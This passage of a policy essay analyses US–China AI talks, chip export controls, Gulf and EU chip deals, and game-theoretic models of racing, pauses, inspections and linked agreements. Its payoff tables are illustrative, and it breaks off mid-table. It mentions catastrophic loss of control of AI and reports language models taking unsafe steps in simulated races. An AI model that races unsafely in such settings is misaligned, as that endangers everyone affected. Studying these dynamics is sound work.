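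Bessent expected the AI dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is a much smaller step than letting outsiders test a model, because each side can describe its methods without revealing any results. Neither side has promised to delay a release because of test results. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

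Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent's account in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that the agreement appears in no written statement released after the talks. Bessent described it once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering major military operations. Under the second description, a drone that chose its own target in a small operation might not be covered. No text settles which description is right, and it is hard to see how either country could check whether the other was complying.

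Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. It took effect on the day of the meeting. Exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company headquartered in China access to more computing power than roughly 760 H200s provide. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes, and it requires licences for certain shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the restrictions deviated from the leaders' consensus, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*.

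### Did it help to keep export controls off the table?

US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in September that the American side had taken "off the table" all export controls that were national security issues, and that nobody had raised them in the AI talks between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng a few days earlier. This is the deliberate separation of issues that Conconi contrasts with conditionality. It is also much the same as Amodei's proposal to seek Chinese cooperation on safety while keeping the controls.

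The record offers some support for negotiating AI safety separately from other issues. China tied AI safety to chip controls in its 2024 Geneva talks with the United States, and the talks made no progress. In 2026 the two governments kept the subjects separate and agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel. A narrow agreement like an incident channel should not need a trade, because a warning about a runaway AI system is useful to whoever receives it and does the sender little harm beyond embarrassment.

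But several other things had changed by 2026. China had made progress with its own chips, and Mythos had made AI risks more concrete to both governments. China's earlier demand also hadn't blocked every agreement, since Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. So the comparison can't show that separating the issues caused the later agreements, but it does suggest that modest safety agreements don't have to wait for a settlement on chips.

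The separation was also less complete than Greer's phrase implies. The affiliates rule was an export control, and Washington had traded it a year earlier. The qualification "that are national security issues" lets the administration decide which controls to trade, which fits Musgrave's view that presidents choose the linkages that suit them. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Nvidia exports to a suspected smuggler to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* cites US media reports that Trump had also put off tougher chip limits. If these accounts are right, American restraint on new chip rules is part of what China receives for its restraint on rare earths, though no one has put that in writing.

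Unwritten trades are hard for outsiders to detect. Triolo thinks neither government would acknowledge progress on chip controls, because hardliners at home would attack anything that looked like a concession. So the absence of chips from the official statements is weak evidence that the leaders left them out of the bargain.

A related hope is that easy deals will build the trust needed for hard ones. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the consultant George Chen gave this as a reason for the US and China to start with farm trade. So far there is little sign that this has worked for AI chips. After a year of commercial deals, Washington tightened its chip controls again, and The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the dispute might affect the AI safety dialogue. The economist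 Guo Shan, speaking to CNA, saw the unfinished tariff deal as a bad sign for any larger agreement.

### What is a chip licence worth to China?

In the worked example, B gained 5 from chips and lost 3 from accepting outside tests. Suppose B's government values the chips at only 2. It would refuse the full package, which would leave it with −1, but would still accept less than two thirds of the testing in return for all the chips. If it values the chips at 1 or less, no mixture of the two measures benefits both states. A can't fix this by licensing more of the same chips, because A's losses grow along with B's gains.

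China appears to place a low value on the H200. By September, Beijing had let a few companies buy the chip in capped quantities, and Nvidia had taken a $400 million charge for excess stock because of the delay. In November, Bessent was still describing a "paucity of orders". TrendForce, a research firm, expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent in 2026, with Chinese suppliers led by Huawei and Cambricon taking nearly all the rest.

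China's AI companies and its security officials may value the licence differently. Lizzi Lee wrote that the top companies wanted the computing power, especially for work where domestic chips were no real substitute, while security officials did not want to deepen dependence on American technology. The companies might put the licence at 5 and the officials at zero or below. Washington's earlier ban on the H20 gives the officials a good argument against that dependence. Guo thinks Trump has less room to deliver on his promises since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, so even a sincere offer of access may be worth less than it was.

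The November dispute suggests that China still wants American chips. Beijing threatened retaliation when Washington restricted rented computing power, which it would have had little reason to do if that computing power were worthless to Chinese companies. It may have been defending a principle or discouraging further restrictions, but the simplest explanation is that Chinese companies were using the chips. Renting also lets them meet a shortage without committing China's own data centres to Nvidia.

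China may care even more about chipmaking equipment. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would press allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to align with American limits on selling this equipment to China. An analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that such measures were likely to be "a pretty big red line". A promise to leave equipment rules alone might win more concessions from China than an H200 licence would. But Congress could break that promise, and Washington would also give up more, because the equipment would help China make its own chips for years.

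American policy makes this difficulty hard to escape, because Washington licenses the chips it thinks will help China least. Trump has suggested that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips could be sold to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. This may be sensible security policy, but it means the United States offers each chip only after it has lost much of its value to China.

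### The Gulf and Europe

The Gulf states wanted American AI chips and were willing to give something in return. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a huge AI data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates, and to protect American technology from diversion to other countries. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

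These deals were much closer to a conditional trade than the H200 licences were. Each side gave something that the other valued more, and Washington could withhold the next batch of chips if the buyer broke its commitments. The deals were also unusually easy to arrange, because the Gulf states can afford a kind of payment that governments rarely make, they are not the United States' main rivals, and nobody asked them to restrain AI development. The security terms protect Washington's lead over China but do not limit what anyone builds.

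Washington still had leverage over these buyers in late 2026. Gulf states have needed licences for advanced chips since 2023, and the November 2026 rule added its limit on serving Chinese customers. Gulf data centres could previously offer to turn those customers away as part of a deal for chips, but the new rule requires this of data centres everywhere. It also formally rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many chips most countries could buy. Without that general quota, Washington has more freedom to decide what to ask of each country in return for chips.

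The United States relied more on threats with the European Union. In August 2025, the two sides issued a joint framework in which the United States capped most tariffs on European goods at 15 per cent, and the EU said it intended to buy $40 billion of American AI chips and adopt security standards in line with Washington's. Days later, Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules hurt American technology companies. In November, Lutnick suggested that Europe would have to loosen its digital rules to get lower tariffs on steel and aluminium.

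The European Commission insisted that its laws were not up for negotiation, but in the same month it proposed delaying parts of the AI Act. The joint framework did not require the delay, and European companies had been asking for it, so it was not clearly a concession to avoid a tariff dispute. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a March 2026 think-tank paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, lists fear of an American backlash as one cause of the EU's shift towards competitiveness, alongside industry pressure and anxiety about growth. Trump's position had not softened by November 2026, when he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

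If the threats did work, Europe gained only relief from tariffs that Washington had imposed or might impose. A government that gives in to a threat also has to wonder what the other side will demand next.

### Drezner's case against opportunistic linkage

In *The Downside of Tactical Issue Linkage*, the political scientist Drezner (2026) criticises Trump's readiness to link unrelated issues wherever it gives him leverage. After the Beijing summit, Trump said he was holding back a $14 billion arms sale to Taiwan and called it "a very good negotiating chip". He did not say what he wanted for it, but he had been pressing China to buy American aircraft and farm goods. Drezner observes that most American administrations since the Second World War preferred to bargain over each issue separately, under its own institutions and norms. He thinks that approach is correct when those institutions and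 norms seem to work.

He still thinks linkage can make sense for a country with leverage in many areas where the other side is vulnerable. His example is Trump's use of security guarantees to extract economic concessions from allies. China is a harder target because it has leverage of its own, as the rare-earth controls showed.

Taiwan is like State C in the earlier example, which loses from a bargain between two other states. Feifei Hung, also writing for DigiChina, warned that Taiwan's fate increasingly depends on negotiations it has no part in. The United States could also lose, because American AI companies depend on chips made by Taiwan's TSMC. A president who trades away some of Taiwan's security for soybean sales is therefore also putting the American lead in AI at risk.

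Drezner's preference for separate bargains applies to AI only to the extent that AI meets his condition of having working institutions. Trade and arms control have had such institutions for decades. The US–China AI dialogue dates from 2026 and has no power to decide anything, so a government that insists on negotiating AI separately may not have much of a forum to negotiate in.

### Are binding deals possible?

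Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the think tank Chatham House, doubt that any forum would be enough. They judge binding, enforceable coordination on many aspects of AI governance "close to impossible" at present. Their reasons are that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through international agreements, since it can regulate at home if it chooses, and that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes.

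The half of this argument about China is stronger. If B's loss from outside testing is 30 rather than 3, no plausible supply of chips will make up for it, and linking more issues will not help unless one of them is enormously valuable to B. Negotiators could seek a smaller concession from B, such as incident reports or tests that do not expose the weights, but A would also learn less from these.

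The argument about the United States leaves out that a treaty can trade restraint on American labs for restraint on Chinese ones, while a domestic law can only restrain American labs. This difference won't matter to an administration that wants no restraint on anyone. It might matter a great deal to one that fears Chinese AI, provided that the administration could check China's compliance, which leads back to China's objection.

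Wilkinson and colleagues expect rapid progress only after a crisis makes inaction too damaging, much as the Chernobyl disaster led to agreement on nuclear safety norms. They recommend preparing for one with draft treaties, emergency powers for AI safety institutes and diplomatic back-channels. Events since March 2026 fit this fairly well. Mythos fell well short of a disaster, but alarm about it helped to produce a dialogue and an incident channel within months, though nothing binding. A worse scare might produce more, but it might also persuade each government that it must not let the other get ahead.

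### Could trade agreements carry AI rules?

Kushe and Mugdha (2025), in *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet*, consider a global AI treaty improbable and propose the slower route of writing AI rules into trade agreements, one pair of countries at a time. Countries already exchange concessions across many subjects in trade agreements, and some of these agreements have committees and dispute procedures that an AI dialogue lacks.

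States have traded little over AI in existing agreements. Only 2 per cent of regional trade and digital economy agreements had an explicit AI provision by October 2025, according to World Trade Organization figures that Kushe and Mugdha cite. They trace the first stand-alone article on AI to a 2020 agreement between Australia and Singapore. Most AI provisions commit the parties only to do their best to cooperate or exchange information, so a government that does very little can still claim to comply.

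Kushe and Mugdha propose timetables for making these promises binding, and a joint committee that could interpret the text and carry out audits. They would require countries to notify each other of AI safety incidents and give advance notice of new export controls on chips. They also suggest guaranteeing predictable access to computing power. A country with no frontier labs of its own might accept stricter reporting rules in return.

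The proposal is weakest between rivals. It would require notice of chip controls except in urgent national security circumstances, and the United States justifies its chip controls on China as national security measures. If such a clause had existed in November 2026, Washington could probably have invoked the exception for the remote-access rule. The United States and China also have no free trade agreement to which they could attach such a clause. Even between friendly governments, enforcement can be slow, as it was with Peru's timber.

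The idea looks more practical among countries that already trust each other's courts and customs officers. Incident notification would be a reasonable place to start because it takes little effort and, once an incident becomes public, a country can often tell whether its partner had warned it.

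## Can rivals sustain restraint on AI development without any other trade?

States' bargains over chips, minerals and tariffs have not slowed anyone's AI development. Knowing how far rivals would restrain themselves without a trade on another issue helps show what such a trade could add.

Suppose two labs agree to hold back, and each learns at the end of every year whether the other did. A lab that breaks the deal gains *g* once. Its rival then races too, which costs the lab *l* in every later year. If the lab's discount factor is δ, those losses are worth δ*l* + δ²*l* + δ³*l* + … = δ*l*/(1 − δ) to it today. Breaking the deal doesn't pay if that sum is at least *g*, which rearranges to:

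δ ≥ *g*/(*g* + *l*)

In the earlier game between labs A and B, a lab gained 2 by racing (5 instead of 3) and then lost 2 a year (1 instead of 3), so it needed a discount factor of at least 2/4 = 0.5 to keep to the agreement. If the gain *g* is 6 and the yearly loss *l* is 2, it needs 6/8 = 0.75. A lab with a discount factor of 0.6 would cheat, because losing 2 every year from next year onwards is equivalent to losing 3 today, which is less than the 6 it gains.

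AI development makes the condition harder to meet. If cheating stays hidden for *k* years and gains the cheater *g* in each of them, the condition becomes δ^*k* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *l*). With the same numbers, the required discount factor rises from 0.75 to 0.87 if detection takes two years and to 0.93 if it takes four. The race may also end for good. If there is a 20 per cent chance of that each year, whatever the labs do, a lab with a discount factor of 0.9 behaves as if it were 0.72, which is below the required 0.75, so it cheats. If the labs knew the end date, they would cheat from the start. Nothing can punish cheating in the last year, so both would cheat then, which leaves nothing to lose by cheating the year before, and so on back to the first year. Labs don't know the date, but one that expects its next training run to settle the race has the same reason to cheat as a lab in the last year.

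Meeting the condition only makes restraint possible. If each lab expects the other to race, racing is still its best reply.

### Pacing for profit

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop its AI, from a standstill to full speed. A safety level, representing things like alignment research and institutional readiness, rises at a fixed fraction of full speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below that level. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall, by a smaller amount, with its rival's.

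This example uses invented numbers and assumes a constant risk of disaster whenever capability is above the safety level. Safety advances half as fast as capability does when a firm races. A year of racing raises a firm's own profits by 40 per cent and lowers its rival's by 30 per cent. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each firm's profits grow by an extra 5 percentage points a year (half the difference between 40 and 30). If the risk of disaster is below 5 per cent a year, both firms prefer racing, and no agreement to keep pace with safety can last. Above 20 per cent (half of 40), the firms would not race permanently, because a firm in the lead would slow down for a while even if its rival never did. Between 5 and 20 per cent, the firms could settle into either racing or keeping pace with safety, though both would be better off keeping pace.

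Fiercer competition makes pacing easier to sustain in this model, because firms that race equally hard mostly cancel out each other's gains. If a year of racing lowered the rival's profits by 38 per cent, joint racing would add only 1 point a year, and the firms could sustain pacing to avoid a risk of little more than 1 per cent.

In the middle range, the firms can sustain pacing with a simple rule: both pace as long as both have done so, and both race forever once either has not. If each sees the other's speed immediately, a firm that cheats has no time to pull ahead before the other responds. The one-off gain *g* then almost vanishes, so the rule works as long as each firm does better when both pace than when both race.

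Real labs have models that outsiders haven't seen, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay before a rival can observe new capabilities. A lab that cheats can use the delay to build a lasting lead. In the example above, with future profits discounted at 20 per cent a year, pacing can survive a delay of at most about 5 months if the risk is 6 per cent a year, 16 months at 8 per cent and three and a half years at 12 per cent. Independent evaluators working inside each lab would shorten the delay, so they matter most when the risk is barely high enough to justify pacing.

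In the model, firms keep racing if capability is already far above the safety level, because waiting for safety to catch up costs too much. This is awkward for people who call for pacing, most of whom think that safety research is already behind. However, Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, and a lab that also cared about the harm to everyone else would slow down at lower levels of risk.

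Detecting a rival's actions faster can also undermine restraint. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop only permanently and that suspect their rival may be a type that never stops. If they trust each other too little, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. In this middle case, faster detection can at first make stopping at once unstable, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

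### When a leader and a follower would both pause

States differ from these matched firms because one state is usually ahead. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a leader and a follower that each choose once between observing a moratorium and racing to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant work. A state that wins safely gets 1, and in a winner-takes-all race the other gets 0. If the winner loses control of its AI, both get −*C*. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a racer that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, an estimate based on expert surveys. A state that pauses and still wins runs no such risk.

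Let *P* be the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. When the states are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence, the formulas come to roughly this:

- A state will pause if its rival pauses when *C* is at least 5.2*P* − 1.
- A state will pause even if its rival races when *C* is at least 19.7*P* − 1.

The table applies these formulas to equal rivals and to a leader with an 88 per cent chance of winning.

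| Outcome | Equal rivals | Clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | *C* below 1.6 | *C* below 1.4 |
| Leader pauses, follower races | Never | *C* from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both race or both pause, depending on trust | *C* from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Both pause | *C* above 8.9 | *C* above 3.6 |

A government should therefore pause in either case if it thinks losing control would be ten times as bad as victory would be good. If it thinks the two are about equal, it should race. The follower is harder to persuade than the leader, because it will probably lose a careful race and its best chance of winning is to cut corners. More uncertainty makes pausing easier. If the model's measure of uncertainty doubles, equal rivals can sustain a mutual pause once *C* reaches 0.8, and when *C* is above 2.2, each will pause whatever the other does.

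Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see loss of control as more costly. Their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls, summits and new safety institutes from 2023 to 2025. This shows that concern has spread, but not what a government would give up because of it. The model's use of "moratorium" is also odd, since a state that pauses can still win the race, and without any risk. This is closer to slow and careful development than to a ban. Because the states choose only once, the model can't be used to tell whether a moratorium would survive cheating.

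### Inspections that deter cheating at an acceptable price

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, takes up cheating directly. Two countries pause the development of more capable AI, and either can break out by advancing in secret. Each country's payoffs, before it pays for inspections, are:

| What happens | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| It advances and the other pauses | 3.2 |
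| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses and the other advances | 0.6 |

Gan derives these payoffs from assumptions about what governments want. Survival is worth 1, and strategic control is worth another 4, which the countries split evenly unless one of them breaks out and takes it all. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both race. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A country that breaks out successfully has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe and receiving the full 5, so its payoff is 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2.

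If inspectors find a secret programme in time, the other country restarts its own, and the cheat ends up with 1.0 instead of 3.2. If *q* is the chance of finding it in time, cheating brings no gain when 1.0*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*) is no more than 2.5, so *q* must be at least 0.7/2.2, or 32 per cent. At that threshold, inspections can deter a government that calculates as Gan assumes, even though a breakout would succeed 68 per cent of the time. They offer poor protection against a government that is reckless or misjudges the odds.

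More frequent inspections would catch more breakouts, but both countries have to pay for them. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains when both pause instead of racing. At the start of Gan's example, the most frequent inspections they would pay for have a 49 per cent chance of catching a breakout in time. Inspections therefore have to be frequent enough to deter cheating without costing either country more than it gains from the pause.

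The gap between these limits narrows during the pause. At first, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, so inspectors have that long to detect the cheating. But both countries keep accumulating computing power, which doubles every six months in the example, so a secret programme that started later would need less time to catch up. Inspectors would then have less time to detect it and would have to inspect more often.

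| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Payoff from pausing, after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so the agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, although the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed. Halving the cost of inspections extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling the cost prevents it from starting. If the agreement also commits the follower to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors can verify this, it lasts until month 25.5.

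Gan chose the payoffs and inspection costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. The costs also leave out the secrets that inspectors might learn, which Wilkinson and colleagues gave as China's reason for refusing verification. However, the model also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself, which makes restraint look harder to sustain. Without that assumption, a follower would not be tempted to break out at the start. It would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still be first to build AI that outperforms top human experts.

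Greater danger doesn't always make restraint easier to sustain. Gan also tests the much higher risks in the scenario the model is based on, where a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. At that level of risk, the leader would rather stay paused than respond to a breakout by racing, so its threat to restart isn't credible. No amount of inspection deters the follower until about six months into the pause, when safety research has reduced the risk of a race enough to make the threat credible.

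### Trust or temptation?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, deny that there is much temptation to break out. They start from the usual case for racing, which is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about survival. They argue that the same premises make racing disastrous:

- Rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence and might attack it before it was finished.
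- A system that could defeat every army would be a mortal danger to its own makers if they lost control of it, and progress fast enough to give such an advantage would leave little time to learn how to control it.
- Whoever did control it would have enough power to end democracy at home.

Their conclusion is that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does. With A's payoff first, their example is:

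| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, A expects a payoff of 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9. Katzke and Futerman infer that verification could be far from perfect and still work, especially since a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that satellites can detect.

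How reliable monitoring must be depends heavily on the probabilities involved. Katzke and Futerman also describe a United States that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States cares only about survival and thinks Chinese domination is as bad as extinction, it builds. This is still a trust dilemma, because the United States would hold back if it were certain that China would too. But it would have to be at least 90 per cent sure, and satellites alone may not provide that much certainty.

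All the sources discussed here treat a mutual race as worse than mutual restraint. *The Manhattan Trap* and Gan's model differ on whether a state that advances alone, unpunished, does better than it would under mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman give that state a payoff of 2, compared with 10 under mutual restraint, while Gan gives it 3.2, compared with 2.5. A state that fully trusts its rival has no reason to cheat in Katzke and Futerman's game, but has the most to gain from cheating in Gan's.

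Whether rivals can sustain restraint without another trade depends on how dangerous it is to advance alone and how much more a state values dominance than safety alone. In Gan's example, a state is no longer tempted to advance alone if doing so carries a 34 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 20, or if strategic control is worth half as much. *Racing to Ruin* finds a similar pattern for firms. When the risk is low relative to the profits from going further, each firm keeps going whatever its rival does, but when the risk is high, each will stop if the other does.

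Nobody has measured either quantity. The 15 per cent that Roussel and colleagues take from expert surveys is well below 34, which suggests that the temptation is real if governments value dominance as much as Gan assumes. Katzke and Futerman would reply that surveys about AI leave out the war that a race might start. That is a fair point about an open race, but if a secret breakout succeeds, the rival hasn't noticed it in time to attack. Their case therefore also needs secrecy to be nearly impossible, which is harder to rely on given Gan's result that a breakout gets quicker as computing power accumulates. Negotiators would be wise to plan for temptation, since an agreement that can withstand it will also work if the only problem is trust.

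### People and language models in simulated races

Experiments offer some evidence on how players behave in a race. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had language models play a game that Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had earlier run with people. Two companies race over an unknown number of rounds. In each round, a company can take a safe step, which moves it forward by 1, or an unsafe step, which moves it forward by 1.5 and pays more immediately. The company ahead at the end wins a prize of 100 but may then lose everything. The risk of that loss rises with the company's share of unsafe steps, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the version.

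People took unsafe steps 56 per cent of the time in the first five rounds. The averages for the seven models ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent. People varied widely, while most of the models followed a narrow set of patterns.

The opponent's previous step was the best predictor of a person's next step. This is encouraging for agreements that rely on each side responding to the other's conduct, as the condition *g*/(*g* + *l*) does. People also took more risks when they fell behind, much like the follower in Roussel and colleagues' model. They responded less to danger than theory predicts. In the theoretical benchmark, unsafe steps fall from 98 per cent to 2 per cent when the maximum risk rises from 60 to 90, but the human experiment found no clear difference between those two versions.

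Pham and colleagues also ran races among three, four and five companies, all played by language models. GPT-5-nano took unsafe steps 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of companies. This is weak evidence about the effect of adding rivals, because the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of companies, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk level.

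It is weaker still as a guide to governments or labs. Telling a model to play a risk-loving executive instead of a cautious one raised its share of unsafe steps by 50 to 98 percentage points. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. Unlike in the catastrophe models, a setback in the game hurts only the winner, so players have less reason to restrain each other.

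### Who needs paying to hold back?

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies agreements that rely on extra processors attached to AI chips. These processors could prove to outsiders what a chip has been doing or stop it from breaking agreed rules. The paper sets the value of mutual restraint at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. If winning is worth 1.5 and a race ends in catastrophe 10 per cent of the time, a state that cheats can expect a payoff of 1.35 (1.5 × 0.9) multiplied by its chance of winning. This is more than the 1 it gets from restraint only if that chance is above 74 per cent. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56 per cent, so the result depends a lot on how much states want to win. Where restraint doesn't sustain itself, one side may be able to secure it by offering something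 in return.

The same calculation applies to the decision to join. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning expects 1.08 from racing, so it turns down an agreement worth 1. The laggard expects only 0.27 from racing, so it would gain 0.73 from the agreement. Aarne and Petrie point out that the laggard could offer the leader concessions to join. Here, any concession worth more than 0.08 to the leader would be enough, and the laggard would still gain if it gave up less than 0.73. A concession on another issue, such as mineral supplies, could close the leader's gap.

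In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, the follower is the reluctant party, because their moratorium leaves each state's chance of winning unchanged and the leader therefore gives up little by pausing. Aarne and Petrie's agreement keeps a rough balance of power, which removes the leader's prospect of victory. The United States and China would have to agree on whether a pause preserves or eliminates the American lead before they could work out who should compensate whom.

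If China did turn out to be the side that needed compensation for pausing AI development, advanced chips would be a poor choice, because they would let it advance faster if it broke the agreement. In Gan's example, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up, instead of 12. The pause could then never begin at the baseline cost of inspections.

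## When does bundling issues make a deal harder to break?

A concession on a second issue can persuade a reluctant party to negotiate, and it also gives each party more to lose if it cheats later. Under enforcement linkage, a party that breaks one promise loses the other side's cooperation on both issues.

Suppose two rivals promise to report AI incidents to each other and to observe the pace limit from the previous section. Concealing an incident gains a party 1 once, and losing its rival's reports then costs it 2 a year. Breaking the pace limit gains it 6 once and also costs it 2 a year. The condition *g*/(*g* + *l*) gives the discount factor that each promise needs:

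| | Gain from cheating | Yearly loss afterwards | Required discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting alone | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Pace limit alone | 6 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Both, linked | 7 | 4 | 7/11, about 0.64 |

Under separate agreements, a party with a discount factor of 0.7 would report its incidents but break the pace limit. For it, losing 2 every year from next year onwards is equivalent to losing 4.67 today, which is more than the 1 it could gain by hiding an incident but less than the 6 it could gain by breaking the pace limit. If any breach ends both agreements, a party that means to cheat should break both at once. It would then gain 7 and lose the equivalent of 9.33, so it keeps both promises. The surplus of 3.67 in deterrence from incident reporting more than covers the pace limit's shortfall of 1.33. Spagnolo (2001), in *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation*,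 calls this surplus slack enforcing power.

The bundle's requirement always falls between those of the two separate promises, so linking also puts the safer promise at risk. A party with a discount factor of 0.6 would keep the reporting agreement on its own but break the bundle, because it would gain 7 and lose the equivalent of only 6. Spagnolo accepts that a badly designed link can reduce cooperation, but argues that governments would not choose such a link, so rules against linking can only do harm in his model. World Trade Organization rules discourage retaliation across different areas of trade but do not rule it out. Limão (2002) notes in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies* that Ecuador won permission to ignore its intellectual-property obligations to the European Union in retaliation for the EU's policy on bananas.

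Adding a third promise with the same numbers as incident reporting would lower the required discount factor to 8/14, or 0.57, so the party with a discount factor of 0.6 would keep all three. An issue strengthens a bundle if parties have little to gain from cheating on it and a lot to lose if it collapses. The US–China channel for AI incidents probably meets only the first condition, since neither country depends on it yet. The threat of losing the two countries' tariff cuts may deter cheating more.

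Linking issues matters most when each party would otherwise keep only the agreement that benefits it. In the earlier trade of chips for testing, state A loses 2 a year by easing exports and gains 6 a year from the tests. It would never keep a separate agreement on chips, however patient it was. If the two issues are bundled, A can still cheat by withholding chips while the testers are at work, but it would gain 2 once and then lose 4 a year, so it will keep the deal if its discount factor is at least 1/3. B can cheat by taking the chips and turning the testers away, which would gain it 3 once and then lose it 2 a year, so its discount factor must be at least 0.6.

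### Two of the same promise

The idea comes from the study of price-fixing. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, asked whether firms that compete in several markets find it easier to keep prices high in all of them. In Conconi's restatement of their irrelevance result for governments, linking issues brings no gain if the governments are alike, the issues are alike, and the payoffs on one issue don't affect those on the other. Under those conditions, linking raises the temptation to cheat and the punishment for cheating in the same proportion.

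If a treaty contained two identical pace limits, a party that broke both would gain 12 and lose 4 a year. To keep to the treaty, it would need a discount factor of at least 12/16, or 0.75, the same as for one limit. A limit on models that write software and another on models that design drugs might fit this case, if the temptation to cheat were the same for both. Bundling them would then not make the treaty any harder to break.

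Linking two issues makes a deal easier to sustain if the parties can respond to a breach faster on one issue than on the other. In an example from Thomas (1998), *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, two firms need a discount factor of 0.5 to keep prices up in one market. In the other, they discount the future twice as heavily, as if they met there half as often, and they need 0.71. If they link the two markets, 0.62 is enough for both. Chip shipments and secret training runs might differ in this way, because a buyer notices quickly when chips stop arriving, but a rival may take years to discover a training run.

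There is some evidence that firms behave as the theory predicts. *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?*, a study of airlines, finds that carriers that meet on few routes do not cooperate in setting fares, while those that meet on many sustain almost perfect coordination. Additional shared routes affect coordination only when the carriers share few or a moderate number to begin with. But rival AI developers cannot observe each other's training runs the way airlines can look up each other's fares.

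### When one issue changes the value of another

So far the payoffs on the two issues have simply added up. Spagnolo also considers substitutes, where a government values a gain on one issue less the better it is doing on the other, and complements, where it values the gain more.

To see the effect, take two promises that each have the payoffs of the earlier game between labs A and B (3 a year while both sides keep the promise, 5 in the year a party cheats and 1 a year afterwards). The table shows the discount factor needed to deter each kind of breach, depending on how the party values its total payoff:

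| What the party cares about | Breaking one promise while the other survives | Breaking both |
|---|---|---|
| Total payoff | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Square root of the total (substitutes) | 0.46 | 0.41 |
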